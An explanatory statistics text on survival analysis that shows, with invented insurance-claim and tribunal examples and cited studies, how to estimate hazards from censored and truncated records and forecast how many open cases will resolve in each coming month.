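# Forecasting when open cases will resolve, from past waiting times and the time each has already waited

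## Waiting times, hazards and open cases

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things take to happen, such as how long patients live after surgery, how long machines run before they fail, or how long a lawsuit waits for its ruling. Engineers call much the same methods reliability analysis, economists call them duration analysis, and sociologists call them event history analysis. A lot of the work in these fields compares groups, for instance to find out whether a drug delays relapse. But the methods can also be used to estimate how many cases that have begun but not yet ended will end in each coming month.

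Take an insurance office with invented but convenient numbers. On the morning of 1 June its manager has 120 unsettled claims, each with a start date, and has to plan staffing for the summer. The office starts a claim's clock on the first of the month after the claim arrives, so waiting times run in whole calendar months. Of the 120 claims, 50 started their clocks that very morning, 40 on 1 May, 20 on 1 April and 10 on 1 March. The manager wants to know how many of them will settle in June, how many in July, and so on until the list is empty. (Claims that arrive later need a separate forecast, because nobody yet knows how many there will be.)

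Each of the 120 claims is an **open case**, meaning its clock has started but its event, here settlement, has not yet happened. Its **elapsed wait**, e, is the number of whole months it has waited, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the claims on this list. Claims whose clocks started in the same month form a **cohort**, and the list has four cohorts.

The event must be one that can happen to a case only once. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, explains that failure rates in the sense used here apply to units that leave the population when they fail, and that equipment that is repaired and returned to use needs different models. Similarly, an office that reopens settled claims must decide whether a reopened claim is the old case or a new one before it can count its cases.

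### Three descriptions of the same waiting time

Suppose that of every 100 claims the office has handled in the past, 20 settled in their first month, 24 in the second, 28 in the third, 14 in the fourth and the last 14 in the fifth.

| Month of waiting, k | Open at start of month | Settle during month | f_k | S_k | h_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 80 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
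| 3 | 56 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The **waiting-time distribution**, f_k, is the share of all cases whose event comes in their k-th month. The **survival share**, S_k, is the share still without the event after k months, with S_0 = 1 because every case starts out open. The **hazard**, h_k, is the probability of the event in month k for a case that is still open when the month starts:

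h_k = f_k / S_(k-1)

Suresh, Severn and Ghosh explain in *Survival prediction models* (2022) that the hazard in this month-by-month setting is a conditional probability, so it lies between zero and one. In continuous time, the hazard is a rate per unit of time and can exceed one.

It is easy to confuse f with h. In the third month, f_3 is 0.28 and h_3 is 0.50, although both describe the same 28 settlements, because f_3 is a share of the 100 claims that started and h_3 is a share of the 56 that were left. From the third month to the fourth, f drops by half while the hazard stays the same. A claim that reaches its fourth month is as likely to settle in that month as a claim in its third month was, and f drops only because fewer claims are left to settle. Someone who looked only at f might wrongly conclude that claims get stuck after three months.

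Any one of the three columns is enough to rebuild the other two. The first three months show how.

- From S: the drop in S over a month is f, so f_2 = 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24. Dividing by the share that was open gives h_2 = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30.
- From f: subtracting from 1 gives S, so S_3 = 1 − 0.20 − 0.24 − 0.28 = 0.28, and h follows by division as before.
- From h: a case survives three months by getting through each of them, so S_3 = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.28. Then f_3 = h_3 × S_2 = 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28.

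Kvamme and Borgan (2021) set out these identities in *Continuous and discrete-time survival prediction with neural networks*. They note that the choice between fitting f and fitting h makes no difference with classical statistical models but can with neural networks. In their simulations and real data sets, the networks built on the hazard did slightly better.

The hazard also works well for cases that can end in more than one way, such as claims that end in payment, refusal or withdrawal. *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks* gives each kind of ending its own hazard, and the overall hazard is their sum. A manager who only needs to know how many claims will close can use the overall hazard alone.

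So far the office has watched every past claim to its end, but real records are rarely so complete. The ten claims with e = 3 have each gone three months without settling, so the office knows only that their full waiting times are longer than three months. This is **censoring**, which means knowing only that a case had not had its event when observation stopped. Censored cases can make up most of the data. *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers* (Hong, Meeker and McCalley, 2009) uses records of 710 transformers belonging to an American energy company, of which 62 had failed and 648 were still running when the records closed in March 2008. An analyst who averaged only the lifetimes of the 62 would underestimate how long transformers last, because longer-lived transformers are more likely to be among the 648.

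### What the wait so far is worth

How a two-month wait affects a case's chance of ending soon depends on how the hazard changes over time. The table below gives three hazard patterns and, for each, the chance that a case ends within the next two months, first for a new case and then for one that has already waited two months.

| Hazard in months 1 to 4 | New case (e = 0) | Case with e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
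| Constant: 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Rising: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 28% | 76% |
| Falling: 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 76% | 28% |

Each figure is one minus the chance of staying open through both months. For the waiting case under the rising hazard, that is 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.76. When people call something "due", they have a rising hazard in mind, as with a part that is wearing out or a case moving up a queue. Replies to letters have a falling hazard. Most people who are going to answer do so quickly, and each week of silence makes an answer in the following week less likely.

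Under the constant hazard, the elapsed wait does not affect the distribution of the remaining wait, and statisticians call such a waiting time **memoryless**. The standard example is tossing a coin until it lands heads, because a run of tails does not change the chance of heads on the next toss. Only a constant hazard has this property. If the elapsed wait is irrelevant, a case that has waited e months must have the same chance of staying open for one more month as a new case has of staying open through its first, so S_(e+1) / S_e = S_1 for every e. The left-hand side is 1 − h_(e+1), so every hazard equals 1 − S_1.

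*Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (2017), which applies these methods to people who stop playing a video game, identifies the distributions that result from a constant hazard as geometric when time comes in steps and exponential when it is continuous. In the geometric distribution, f_k falls from the start. With a hazard of 0.3, it is 0.30 in the first month, 0.21 in the second and 0.147 in the third. The event is therefore always most likely to happen in the first month, even though the risk is the same in every month for a case that reaches it.

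The start dates are worth keeping for the claims manager because the office's hazard changes with how long a claim has waited. If the hazard were 0.3 in every month, about 36 of the 120 claims would settle in June regardless of their start dates. With the office's actual hazards, about 24 would settle if all 120 were new, and about 60 if all had already waited two months.

### The Weibull curve

The office can read its hazards off a table because no claim has ever taken longer than five months. But forecasts often have to extend past the end of the records. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, describe a fleet of nuclear steam generators with 20,000 tubes in total. Inspectors found one cracked tube after the first year, one more in the second and six more in the third, and the forecast had to run to the end of the tenth. A table of past cases can't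 give a hazard for year eight when the oldest tube is three years old, so the forecaster has to assume a formula for the hazard curve and estimate its constants from the early years' data.

The usual choice in reliability work is the **Weibull distribution**, whose survival share is

S(t) = exp[−(t/eta)^beta]

Here eta sets the time scale. At t = eta the survival share is exp(−1), about 37%, whatever the value of beta. The shape comes from beta: below 1 the hazard falls with time, at 1 it is constant (and the Weibull is then the exponential), and above 1 it rises. To get monthly hazards out of the curve, take h_k = 1 − S(k)/S(k−1). With eta at four months:

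| beta | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | h_4 | S_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In all three rows, the same share of cases is still open after four months. A forecaster who knew only that share could not tell whether few or many of those cases would resolve in the fifth month.

NIST gives an example with car fuel pumps, where beta is 1.5, eta is 8,000 hours of use and a typical pump runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of new pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, a pump that has survived its first five years has a 48% chance of failing in the next five. If beta were 1, the two figures would be equal.

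Estimating beta requires judgement about how to treat the data. When Hong and colleagues fitted Weibull curves to their transformers, beta was near 2 for the older designs and near 5 for the newer ones, so both groups wear out, the newer one more abruptly. But seven of the 710 records were for units that had failed within five years of installation, apparently from defects, and counting them as failures made the hazard look roughly constant, as if a transformer's age did not matter. Engineers knew that the insulation ages, so a constant hazard could not be right for the units still in service. The analysts therefore treated the seven as censored at the moment they failed. This is defensible if no defective units remain in the fleet, which they assumed.

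### Two clocks

So far, hazards have depended only on the time since the case began, but they can also depend on the calendar date. Suppose half of the office's claims staff take their holidays in August. Settlements will slow down for every open claim, but the cohort that started on 1 June will then be in its third month of waiting, the May cohort in its fourth and the April cohort in its fifth. The slowdown will therefore appear in a different row of the table for each cohort. A table organised only by elapsed wait can't represent this effect, because it has one hazard for the third month of waiting, whether that month falls in summer or in February.

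Epidemiologists draw this situation as a Lexis diagram. *Fast Calculation of Calendar Time-, Age- and Duration Dependent Time at Risk* (Brinks, 2012) describes a version with calendar time on one axis and age on the other, in which each person is a line from the point of entry to the point of exit. Calendar time and age increase at the same rate, so the lines are diagonal. For the claims office, the elapsed wait replaces age, each cohort is one diagonal, and August is a vertical strip that crosses all of them.

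Statisticians can estimate a hazard on two time scales at once. *TwoTimeScales* (Carollo, Eilers and colleagues, 2026) presents software that fits a smooth surface of hazards, and demonstrates it on 2,982 breast cancer patients, of whom 1,229 died. The example uses the patient's age and the time since surgery rather than the calendar date and the elapsed wait, but in both pairs the difference between the two scales is constant for each case. For a patient it is her age at surgery, and for a claim it is the start date.

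That fixed difference can itself change the hazard. Makers over-engineered the energy company's old transformers, so they outlast the new ones. This effect stays with each unit in the cohort for life, whatever the date, whereas a slow August temporarily affects every cohort.

### Where forecasters use the calculation

The life table is the oldest table of the same kind as the claims table, with ages in place of months and deaths in place of settlements. According to NIST, reliability methods began as a tool for nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers to set profitable rates. Manufacturers now use the calculation to forecast warranty returns, and trial planners use it to estimate when enough patients will have relapsed for an analysis to go ahead. Seismologists use it to estimate the probability that a fault will rupture again, given the time since its last rupture.

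Reliability statisticians call the problem **within-sample prediction**. As Tian and colleagues define it, this means predicting a future count for the same units that supplied the data. The more familiar new-sample prediction uses past data to predict the behavior of a unit from a separate, independent sample, such as how long a pump still in the factory will last. In one of their within-sample examples, 10,000 units of a product went into service in a single month, and 80 failed over the next 48 months. Management wanted a range for the number of failures among the remaining 9,920 over the following year. Those units, as censored cases, also provide most of the evidence for the forecast.

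That product has a single cohort, so every surviving unit has the same elapsed wait and the same probability of failing in the coming year. Staggered starts are more common. In another of their examples, aircraft engine bearing cages entered service at different times. Six have failed so far, and 1,697 are still running after varying hours of use. The claims office also has staggered starts, with four cohorts on its list and a different June hazard for each of the three youngest.

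## Estimating the waiting-time distribution from past cases

An office can estimate its hazards even if many of its recorded cases are still open. For each month of waiting, an analyst using the **life-table estimator** counts only the cases the office watched through that month and calculates the share that resolved during it.

In another invented example, a tribunal opened 100 cases on the first of each month from January to June. The event is a ruling, and the records stop on 30 June. To keep the arithmetic simple, all six cohorts receive rulings at exactly the same pace, which real cohorts never do.

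| Clock started | Rulings in month 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Still open on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 February | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | | 10 |
| 1 March | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | | | 20 |
| 1 April | 10 | 20 | 30 | | | | 40 |
| 1 May | 10 | 20 | | | | | 70 |
| 1 June | 10 | | | | | | 90 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 235 |

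The blank cells are months that had not happened yet when the records stopped.

### The life table

The first step is to count the cases **at risk** in each month of waiting, meaning those that were open when the month began and that the tribunal tracked throughout it. All 600 were at risk in their first month. The June cohort drops out in month two, because its second month is July. That leaves five cohorts with 90 open cases each, or 450. Month three has four cohorts with 70 open cases each, or 280.

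The hazard for each month is the number of rulings that month divided by the number of cases at risk, so h_3 = 120 / 280 = 0.429. We then calculate S and f from the hazards as we did for the claims office, so S_3 = (1 − 0.100) × (1 − 0.222) × (1 − 0.429) = 0.40.

| Month of waiting, k | At risk | Rulings | h_k | S_k | f_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 450 | 100 | 0.222 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
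| 3 | 280 | 120 | 0.429 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 40 April cases that are still open count as at risk in months one, two and three but in no later month, because the tribunal has observed them for only three months. The table stops at month six, with 5% of cases still open, because the tribunal has not observed any case for longer.

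Kaplan and Meier (1958) introduced the general form of this estimator in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. In their version, the periods can shrink until each contains a single event, so the analyst does not have to choose a width. They called it the product-limit estimate, but most people now call it the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Kaplan and Meier illustrate the product-limit estimate with a test to find what share of items lasts two years. The test begins with 100 items at the start of 1955, and 1,000 more join a year later. Of the first batch, 70 fail in their first year and 15 in their second. Of the second batch, 750 fail in their first year, and then the test ends. Dropping the 250 second-batch survivors, because their full lifetimes are unknown, leaves 15 two-year survivors out of 850 items, or 1.8%. The first batch alone gives 15 out of 100, or 15%. The product-limit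 estimate uses both batches for the first year, which 280 of 1,100 items survive, and the first batch alone for the second year, which 15 of 30 survive. Multiplying these two survival rates gives 280/1,100 × 15/30, or 12.7%.

The tribunal could also be more cautious and use only its January cohort, the one group it has followed for the full six months. Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate. It would give the same hazards here, but the figure for month one would come from 100 cases instead of 600, so its margin of error would be about two and a half times as wide.

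### Counting only the closed cases

The most common mistake is to tabulate only the closed cases. The tribunal has 365 closed cases, of which 60 took one month, 100 took two months, and so on.

| Month of waiting, k | Share of closed cases | Hazard from those shares | Hazard from the life table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
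| 4 | 0.164 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The mean wait among the closed cases is 2.71 months, while the life table gives a mean of 3.16 months for all cases that resolve within six months. Short waits are overrepresented among the closed cases because six cohorts are old enough to include a one-month wait, but only one is old enough to include a six-month wait. Hazards estimated from the closed cases alone are too high in every row, and a forecast that used them would predict that the open cases resolve too soon.

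The opposite mistake is to treat every open case as if it had already gone six months without a ruling. This makes 235 of 600 cases, or 39%, appear to last longer than six months, when the right figure is 5%. The history of the 1958 paper describes the same error in studies of patients, where it overstates survival.

Epidemiologists have written most of the recent guidance on this problem, because during an outbreak they have to estimate delays, such as the time from infection to symptoms, before many of them have ended. They call data **right-truncated** when a case is recorded only after its event has happened. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, point out that discarding the open cases turns censored data into truncated data. They cite an estimate of the COVID-19 incubation period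 in early 2020, which was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected estimate implied that catching 99% of cases would take a 10-day quarantine, and the corrected estimate implied 14 days.

Fast growth in intake makes the bias worse, because more of the cases are recent, and a recent case can be among the closed cases only if its wait was short. If the tribunal's intake had doubled every month, the mean wait among its closed cases would be 2.11 months, a third too low. Epinowcast's *Guide to the statistical models implemented in epidist*, a manual for outbreak software, gives an error of about that size for plausible simulated outbreaks, and Charniga and colleagues put the error at up to 50% when an epidemic grows fast and delays are long. Growth in intake does not bias the life table, because a larger cohort adds to the rulings and to the cases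 at risk in the same proportion.

Some offices tabulate only the cases that closed in the latest month. How badly this goes wrong depends on intake too.

| Intake | Mean wait, all cases closed since January | Mean wait, cases closed in June | Life table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 2.11 | 2.16 | 3.16 |
| Steady | 2.71 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Halves every month | 3.01 | 4.38 | 3.16 |

June's closures give the right estimate when intake is steady, but one that is much too long when intake shrinks, because old, large cohorts then supply most of the closures. Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*. If intake grows at a constant exponential rate r, the share of a period's closures that waited a time t is proportional to exp(−rt) × f(t). When intake doubles monthly, each extra month of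 waiting halves a case's chance of being among the latest closures.

A training exercise from CFRC (2016), a child-welfare research centre at the University of Illinois, shows that grouping cases by year of entry or by year of exit can give opposite trends. The median stay in foster care was 10.5 months for children who entered in 2006 and 10.2 months for those who entered in 2010. For children who left care in those same years, the median rose from 11.2 months to 12.8. A manager who followed only the exits would have thought that stays were getting longer. A fall in the number of children entering care or a drive to close old cases could produce this pattern.

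If an analyst has only a file of closed cases, but it includes start dates, most of the distribution can still be recovered by running the life table backwards from the longest wait. In the tribunal's January cohort, 5 of the 95 rulings within six months came in month six, so 90/95 came within five. In the January and February cohorts together, 20 of the 180 rulings within five months came in month five, so 160/180 came within four. Continuing down to month one and multiplying the fractions gives a distribution with the correct mean of 3.16 months. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for health departments, uses these **reverse-time hazards** and traces the method to actuaries who set reserves for insurance claims. But the backward table cannot show that 5% of cases were still open after six months, because a file of closed cases does not include them.

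The alternative is to fit a curve and divide the probability of each wait by the probability of a wait ending by the cut-off date. The April cohort was observed for three months, so a two-month wait has probability 0.20 / 0.60, or one third. One such correction is enough. Park and colleagues found that right truncation and the effect of growth are equivalent when growth is exponential, and that people who had corrected for both had overcorrected.

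### Records that begin too late

Estimates for the early part of the wait can also be distorted when the records leave out cases that resolved before record-keeping began, a problem called **left truncation**. The transformer records that Hong and colleagues used begin in 1980, but the company had installed many of its transformers before then. A transformer installed in 1960 is in the records only if it lasted at least 20 years. If the analyst counts it as at risk from the day it was installed, the early rows of the table include a unit whose failure could not have been recorded there, and the early hazards come out too low.

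The remedy is to count each case as at risk only from when it came under observation. Suppose the tribunal had also opened 100 cases on 1 November, before its records began, and that 70 of them were still open on 1 January, when a clerk entered them. An analyst who counts those 70 from their first month gets h_1 = 60/670 = 0.090 and h_2 = 100/520 = 0.192, both too low. They belong in the table from month three, where they raise the number at risk from 280 to 350 and the rulings from 120 to 150, and the hazard stays at 0.429. Kaplan and Meier handle late entrants the same way, by counting them as negative losses. *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025) uses the usual name for the resulting estimate, the Lynden-Bell estimator.

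If nearly all cases enter late, very few may be at risk in the first months, and any error in the hazards estimated for those months carries into every later S_k. The encyclopedia article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends replacing the full curve with an estimate of the chance that a case that has already waited some time t0 will last to a later time. A forecaster loses little by this, since the hazards of months one to four no longer matter for a case that has waited four months.

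The correction also assumes that when a case enters the records is unrelated to how long it will take. If the tribunal's clerk had entered only the difficult November cases, the estimated hazard for month three would be too low. *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) addresses the harder problem of entry times that depend on the wait.

### Samples of cases found open on one day

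An office without good archives may sample the cases open today and follow them until they close. Such a sample over-represents long waits, a problem statisticians call **length bias**. If a tribunal with steady intake lists its open cases once a month, a six-month case appears on six lists and a one-month case on only one. Among the 95% of its cases that close within six months, one-month cases are 10.5% of the total but only 3.3% of those on a list, and the mean wait is 3.16 months overall but 3.70 months for listed cases.

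Length bias can make estimated waiting times much too long. *A reevaluation of the duration of survival after the onset of dementia* used a Canadian survey that screened 10,263 people aged 65 or over to find those who already had dementia. People whose illness had progressed quickly were more likely to have died before the survey could reach them. Among the 821 people in the analysis, median survival from the first symptoms was 6.6 years before adjusting for length bias and 3.3 years after.

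A sample of open cases is left-truncated, so the same remedy works. Each case joins the table at the wait it had reached on the sampling day. If intake has been steady, the analyst can instead weight each case by one divided by its full wait. Both methods require the original start dates and follow-up after the sampling day. The US foster-care database used for federal reviews of the states lacked that follow-up. It held snapshots taken six months apart and could not trace a child from entry to exit. *Can AFCARS Be Rescued* (2008) blames the missing follow-up for most of the gap between Illinois's good record and its failure on all seven national standards, though the paper comes from Illinois, which had a stake in the answer.

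### Start dates entered late

Clerks often enter cases days or weeks after they open. If they record the entry date as the start date, all the waits come out too short and have to be recalculated from the filing dates. If they record the correct start date, the newest cohort will still be missing some of its open cases. Suppose 30 of the tribunal's open June cases had not been entered by the end of the month, while all ten of June's first-month rulings had. The table would then show 60 rulings among 570 cases in month one, a hazard of 0.105 instead of 0.100.

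The simplest fix is to end the table at an earlier date, such as 31 May, up to which the records are complete. This also deals with rulings that reach the file late, which make recent hazards look too low. An office that needs the most recent month of data can instead model the delay, as *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (2025) does for events reported late. No method can recover cases that never reach the file, such as the quarter of outbreaks that go unreported in a simulation in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts*.

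### Cases that leave without the event

So far, every closed case in the tribunal example has ended in a ruling. Suppose instead that two in five closures at each wait were withdrawals. Of the 280 cases at risk in month three, 72 would then end in rulings and 48 in withdrawals. The hazard is 72/280 = 0.257 for rulings and 48/280 = 0.171 for withdrawals, which add up to the original table's 0.429. The share still open depends on this total hazard, because a withdrawal takes a case off the list just as a ruling does. The share of all cases that get a ruling in month three is the ruling hazard times the share still open, 0.257 × 0.70 = 0.18. Over six months, 57% of cases get a ruling, 38% are withdrawn and 5% remain open.

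Treating withdrawals as censored and running the life table on the rulings alone estimates the share of cases that would get a ruling if nobody could withdraw. The product of the (1 − ruling hazard) terms over six months is 0.21, which puts that share at 79%. Kaplan and Meier define their estimate in the same way, as the share that would survive "in the absence of such losses". The 79% would be right only if the withdrawn cases would have got rulings at the same rate as the rest. Kaplan and Meier warn that this kind of assumption needs careful scrutiny and cannot be tested from waits and exit types alone. A forecaster who wants to count rulings at the real tribunal, with its withdrawals, can avoid the assumption by using separate hazards for rulings and withdrawals.

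### Precision and smoothing

Each hazard is a proportion, so its standard error is the square root of h_k(1 − h_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number at risk. In the original example, without withdrawals:

| Month of waiting, k | At risk | h_k | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 2 | 450 | 0.222 | 0.020 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| 3 | 280 | 0.429 | 0.030 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
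| 4 | 120 | 0.500 | 0.046 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.500 | 0.079 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.18 to 0.82 |

The hazard for month six comes from ten cases and could be almost anything. For the survival share, analysts use Greenwood's formula, in which d_j is the number of events in month j:

variance of S_k = S_k² × sum over j ≤ k of d_j / [n_j(n_j − d_j)]

This gives a standard error of 0.018 for S_6 = 0.05. A symmetrical interval fits badly near zero, and *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends calculating it on the log(−log S) scale. For the tribunal, that changes the 95% interval from 1.4%–8.6% to 2.2%–9.5%.

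When few cases reach the long waits, the analyst can pool data from neighbouring months. Pooling months four to six gives 85 rulings among 170 case-months at risk, a hazard of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.038, which is a quarter of the standard error for month six alone. Pooling is valid only if the hazard is constant over those months. Using a weighted moving average requires a weaker assumption, and fitting a formula such as the Weibull requires a stronger one.

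Researchers disagree about how much to rely on formulas. Charniga and colleagues advise fitting several standard curves, including the gamma, lognormal and Weibull, and comparing them with one another and with the data, because other people can use a fitted curve more easily than a table. *Nonparametric serial interval estimation with uniform mixtures* objects that tools of this kind impose a shape rather than letting the data determine it. If a forecaster has hundreds of cases at risk in the early months, the raw hazards for those months are good enough. They also provide a check on any curve meant for later months, since there is no reason to trust a curve in the sixth month if it fits the first three badly.

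Using more history also reduces the standard errors, but older cases may have resolved at a different pace. Park and colleagues found that reporting delays in records from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone varied over time by far more than any bias from truncation or censoring. This is a reason to give recent months more weight.

### Choosing the width of the period

The period should be no wider than the one the forecast is for, since monthly hazards can't be used to forecast the week of a ruling. Narrower periods make each h_k noisier, because fewer events fall in each one, but they don't make the survival share S noisier. If every open case is observed until it resolves or the period ends, splitting the period doesn't change S or its standard error at the period's end, because the extra terms cancel.

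When cases drop out partway through a wide period, the estimated hazard depends on when they left. Suppose that in month four, with 120 cases at risk and 60 rulings, the tribunal also lost track of 20 cases on unknown dates. If all 20 were lost after the last ruling, the hazard is 60/120 = 0.50, and if all were lost before the first, it is 60/100 = 0.60. The usual compromise is to subtract half the losses from the number at risk, which gives 60/110 = 0.55. Kaplan and Meier recommend this for its simplicity, but warn that the main danger is an uneven mix of losses and events within the period. Shorter periods narrow the gap between the two extremes.

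The accuracy of the recorded dates limits how short the periods can usefully be. If clerks enter a week's rulings every Friday, daily hazards will mostly reflect the clerks' routine. According to *Nowcast-It*, most outbreak analysts use weeks for this reason, as a compromise between fine detail and irregular reporting. Rounding also makes the length of a wait uncertain. Two events recorded only as March and May could be little more than one month apart or nearly three. This matters most when waits are short compared with the period. Influenza incubates for only one or two days, so even daily dates are coarse for it. When the analyst wants a continuous curve, software such as *primarycensored* (Abbott, Brand and colleagues, 2026) can allow for rounding at both ends of a delay. An office that only needs monthly counts can use whole months, as long as it starts the clock by the same rule for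 past and open cases.

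## Conditioning on the elapsed wait and adding up the cases

The life table follows cases from their first day, but most cases on a list have already been waiting for some time. Of every 100 cases the tribunal opens, 70 are still open after two months. The tribunal rules on 30 of those 70 in the third month, 20 in the fourth, 10 in the fifth and 5 in the sixth, and the last 5 take longer. If a forecaster knows only that a case has gone two months without a ruling, it could be any one of the 70. Its chance of a ruling next month is 30/70, or 0.429, and its chance the month after is 20/70, or 0.286.

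In general, a case that has waited e periods has its event in the j-th future period with probability

f_(e+j) / S_e

For the case above, the chance of resolving next month is f_3 / S_2 = 0.30 / 0.70. When j is 1, as here, the formula reduces to the hazard h_(e+1).

The hazards lead to the same answer by another route. To have its event in the j-th future period, a case must get through the j − 1 periods before it and then meet the hazard in the next one:

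f_(e+j) / S_e = (1 − h_(e+1)) × … × (1 − h_(e+j−1)) × h_(e+j)

The two sides are equal because f_(e+j) = h_(e+j) × S_(e+j−1), and S_(e+j−1) is S_e multiplied by the chance of remaining open through each period from e+1 to e+j−1. Dividing by S_e leaves only the terms for periods after e. For a tribunal case that has waited one month, the chance of a ruling in the third month from now is (1 − 0.222) × (1 − 0.429) × 0.5 = 0.222, which matches f_4 / S_1 = 0.20 / 0.90. The calculation does not use the hazards for periods the case has already waited through, so an error in the first month's hazard does not affect this case's forecast.

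Multiplying hazards is also safer than dividing survival shares at long waits. *Generalized survival energy models with exogenous covariates for mortality prediction* (2026), which applies the division to people who come under observation partway through life, warns that the ratio can be unstable when survival shares are extremely small. If a table rounds survival shares to two decimals and gives 0.02 after ten months and 0.01 after eleven, the chance of the event in month eleven appears to be 0.50, but it could be anywhere from zero to 0.80 before rounding. Using unrounded hazards avoids this problem, but it can't make up for having too few past cases with waits that long.

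Cancer researchers call the same calculation conditional survival, and use it to show how a patient's outlook changes the longer they go without a relapse. *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* (Okui, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) pooled 2,268 patients from 11 trials. Among those with squamous cell carcinoma, the chance of five further years without recurrence or death was 47.9% at the start, 63.0% for patients who had already gone one year, and 81.2% for those who had gone four. Okui and colleagues note that rerunning the Kaplan–Meier estimate on only the patients who reached a given year, counting time from that year, gives identical figures.

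A forecaster planning the coming months needs a figure that counts forward from today, so it is important to check which future period a published figure covers. *Conditional survival analysis and real-time prognosis prediction* gives a table of conditional survival rates for colon cancer patients after surgery. Of these patients, 88.6% lived one year and 79.9% lived two, so a patient who has lived one year has a 79.9 / 88.6 = 90.2% chance of living a second. The chance of reaching the fifth anniversary of surgery rises from 60.2% on the day of the operation to 91.4% after four years, but much of that rise comes from having less time left to survive. The chance of living five *more* years rises only from 60.2% to 70.0%.

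### From one case to a whole list

The expected count for a future period is the sum of all the open cases' probabilities for that period. Cases with the same elapsed wait share a probability, so the forecaster can handle them together:

1. Count the open cases at each elapsed wait e, and call that number n_e.
2. For each e and each future period j, multiply n_e by f_(e+j) / S_e.
3. For each j, add the results over all values of e.

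Take a second, smaller tribunal with the same hazards as the first (0.10, 0.222, 0.429, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5). On 1 July it has 100 open cases. Of these, 40 started that morning, 30 on 1 June, 20 on 1 May and 10 on 1 April.

| Elapsed wait, e | Open cases | July | August | September | Still open after September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 × 0.100 = 4.00 | 40 × 0.200 = 8.00 | 40 × 0.300 = 12.00 | 16.00 |
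| 1 | 30 | 30 × 0.222 = 6.67 | 30 × 0.333 = 10.00 | 30 × 0.222 = 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 × 0.429 = 8.57 | 20 × 0.286 = 5.71 | 20 × 0.143 = 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 × 0.500 = 5.00 | 10 × 0.250 = 2.50 | 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total | 100 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 22.8 | 26.8 |

The tribunal should expect more rulings in August than in July, although fewer of these cases will be left, because the 40 newest cases are approaching the waiting times at which rulings are most common. A manager who assumed that 24% of the remaining cases would resolve each month would forecast 18 rulings in August and 14 in September.

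The table stops at September because the April cases will enter their seventh month in October, and the tribunal has no hazard estimate for month seven. Only about one of those cases should still be open by then, so a rough guess at that hazard would add little error to the October forecast.

Expected counts add up this way even if the cases are not independent, as when one judge's illness delays many of them. Dependence affects how much the actual count is likely to differ from the expected one, which a later section covers.

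Hong and colleagues used the same steps to forecast transformer failures month by month for ten years, with separate lifetime distributions for the 449 older units and the 199 newer ones. The probabilities can also differ between cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) bases its forecast for a childhood leukaemia trial on a separate probability for each event-free patient, calculated from that patient's characteristics and follow-up so far.

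### Two errors on the same list

The easiest mistake is to leave out the division by S_e. The July forecast then becomes 40 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.20 = 18.0, about a quarter too low. Only 40% of cases are still open after three months, so the ten April cases are probably what remains of about 25. The fourth-month share of 0.20 applies to those original 25 and gives five rulings, but leaving out the division applies it to the remaining ten and gives only two.

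You can catch this error by checking that, in each row, the expected events in all future periods plus the cases that outlast the table equal the number of open cases. Without the division, the rows for this list add up to 85, which is 15 fewer than the number of open cases.

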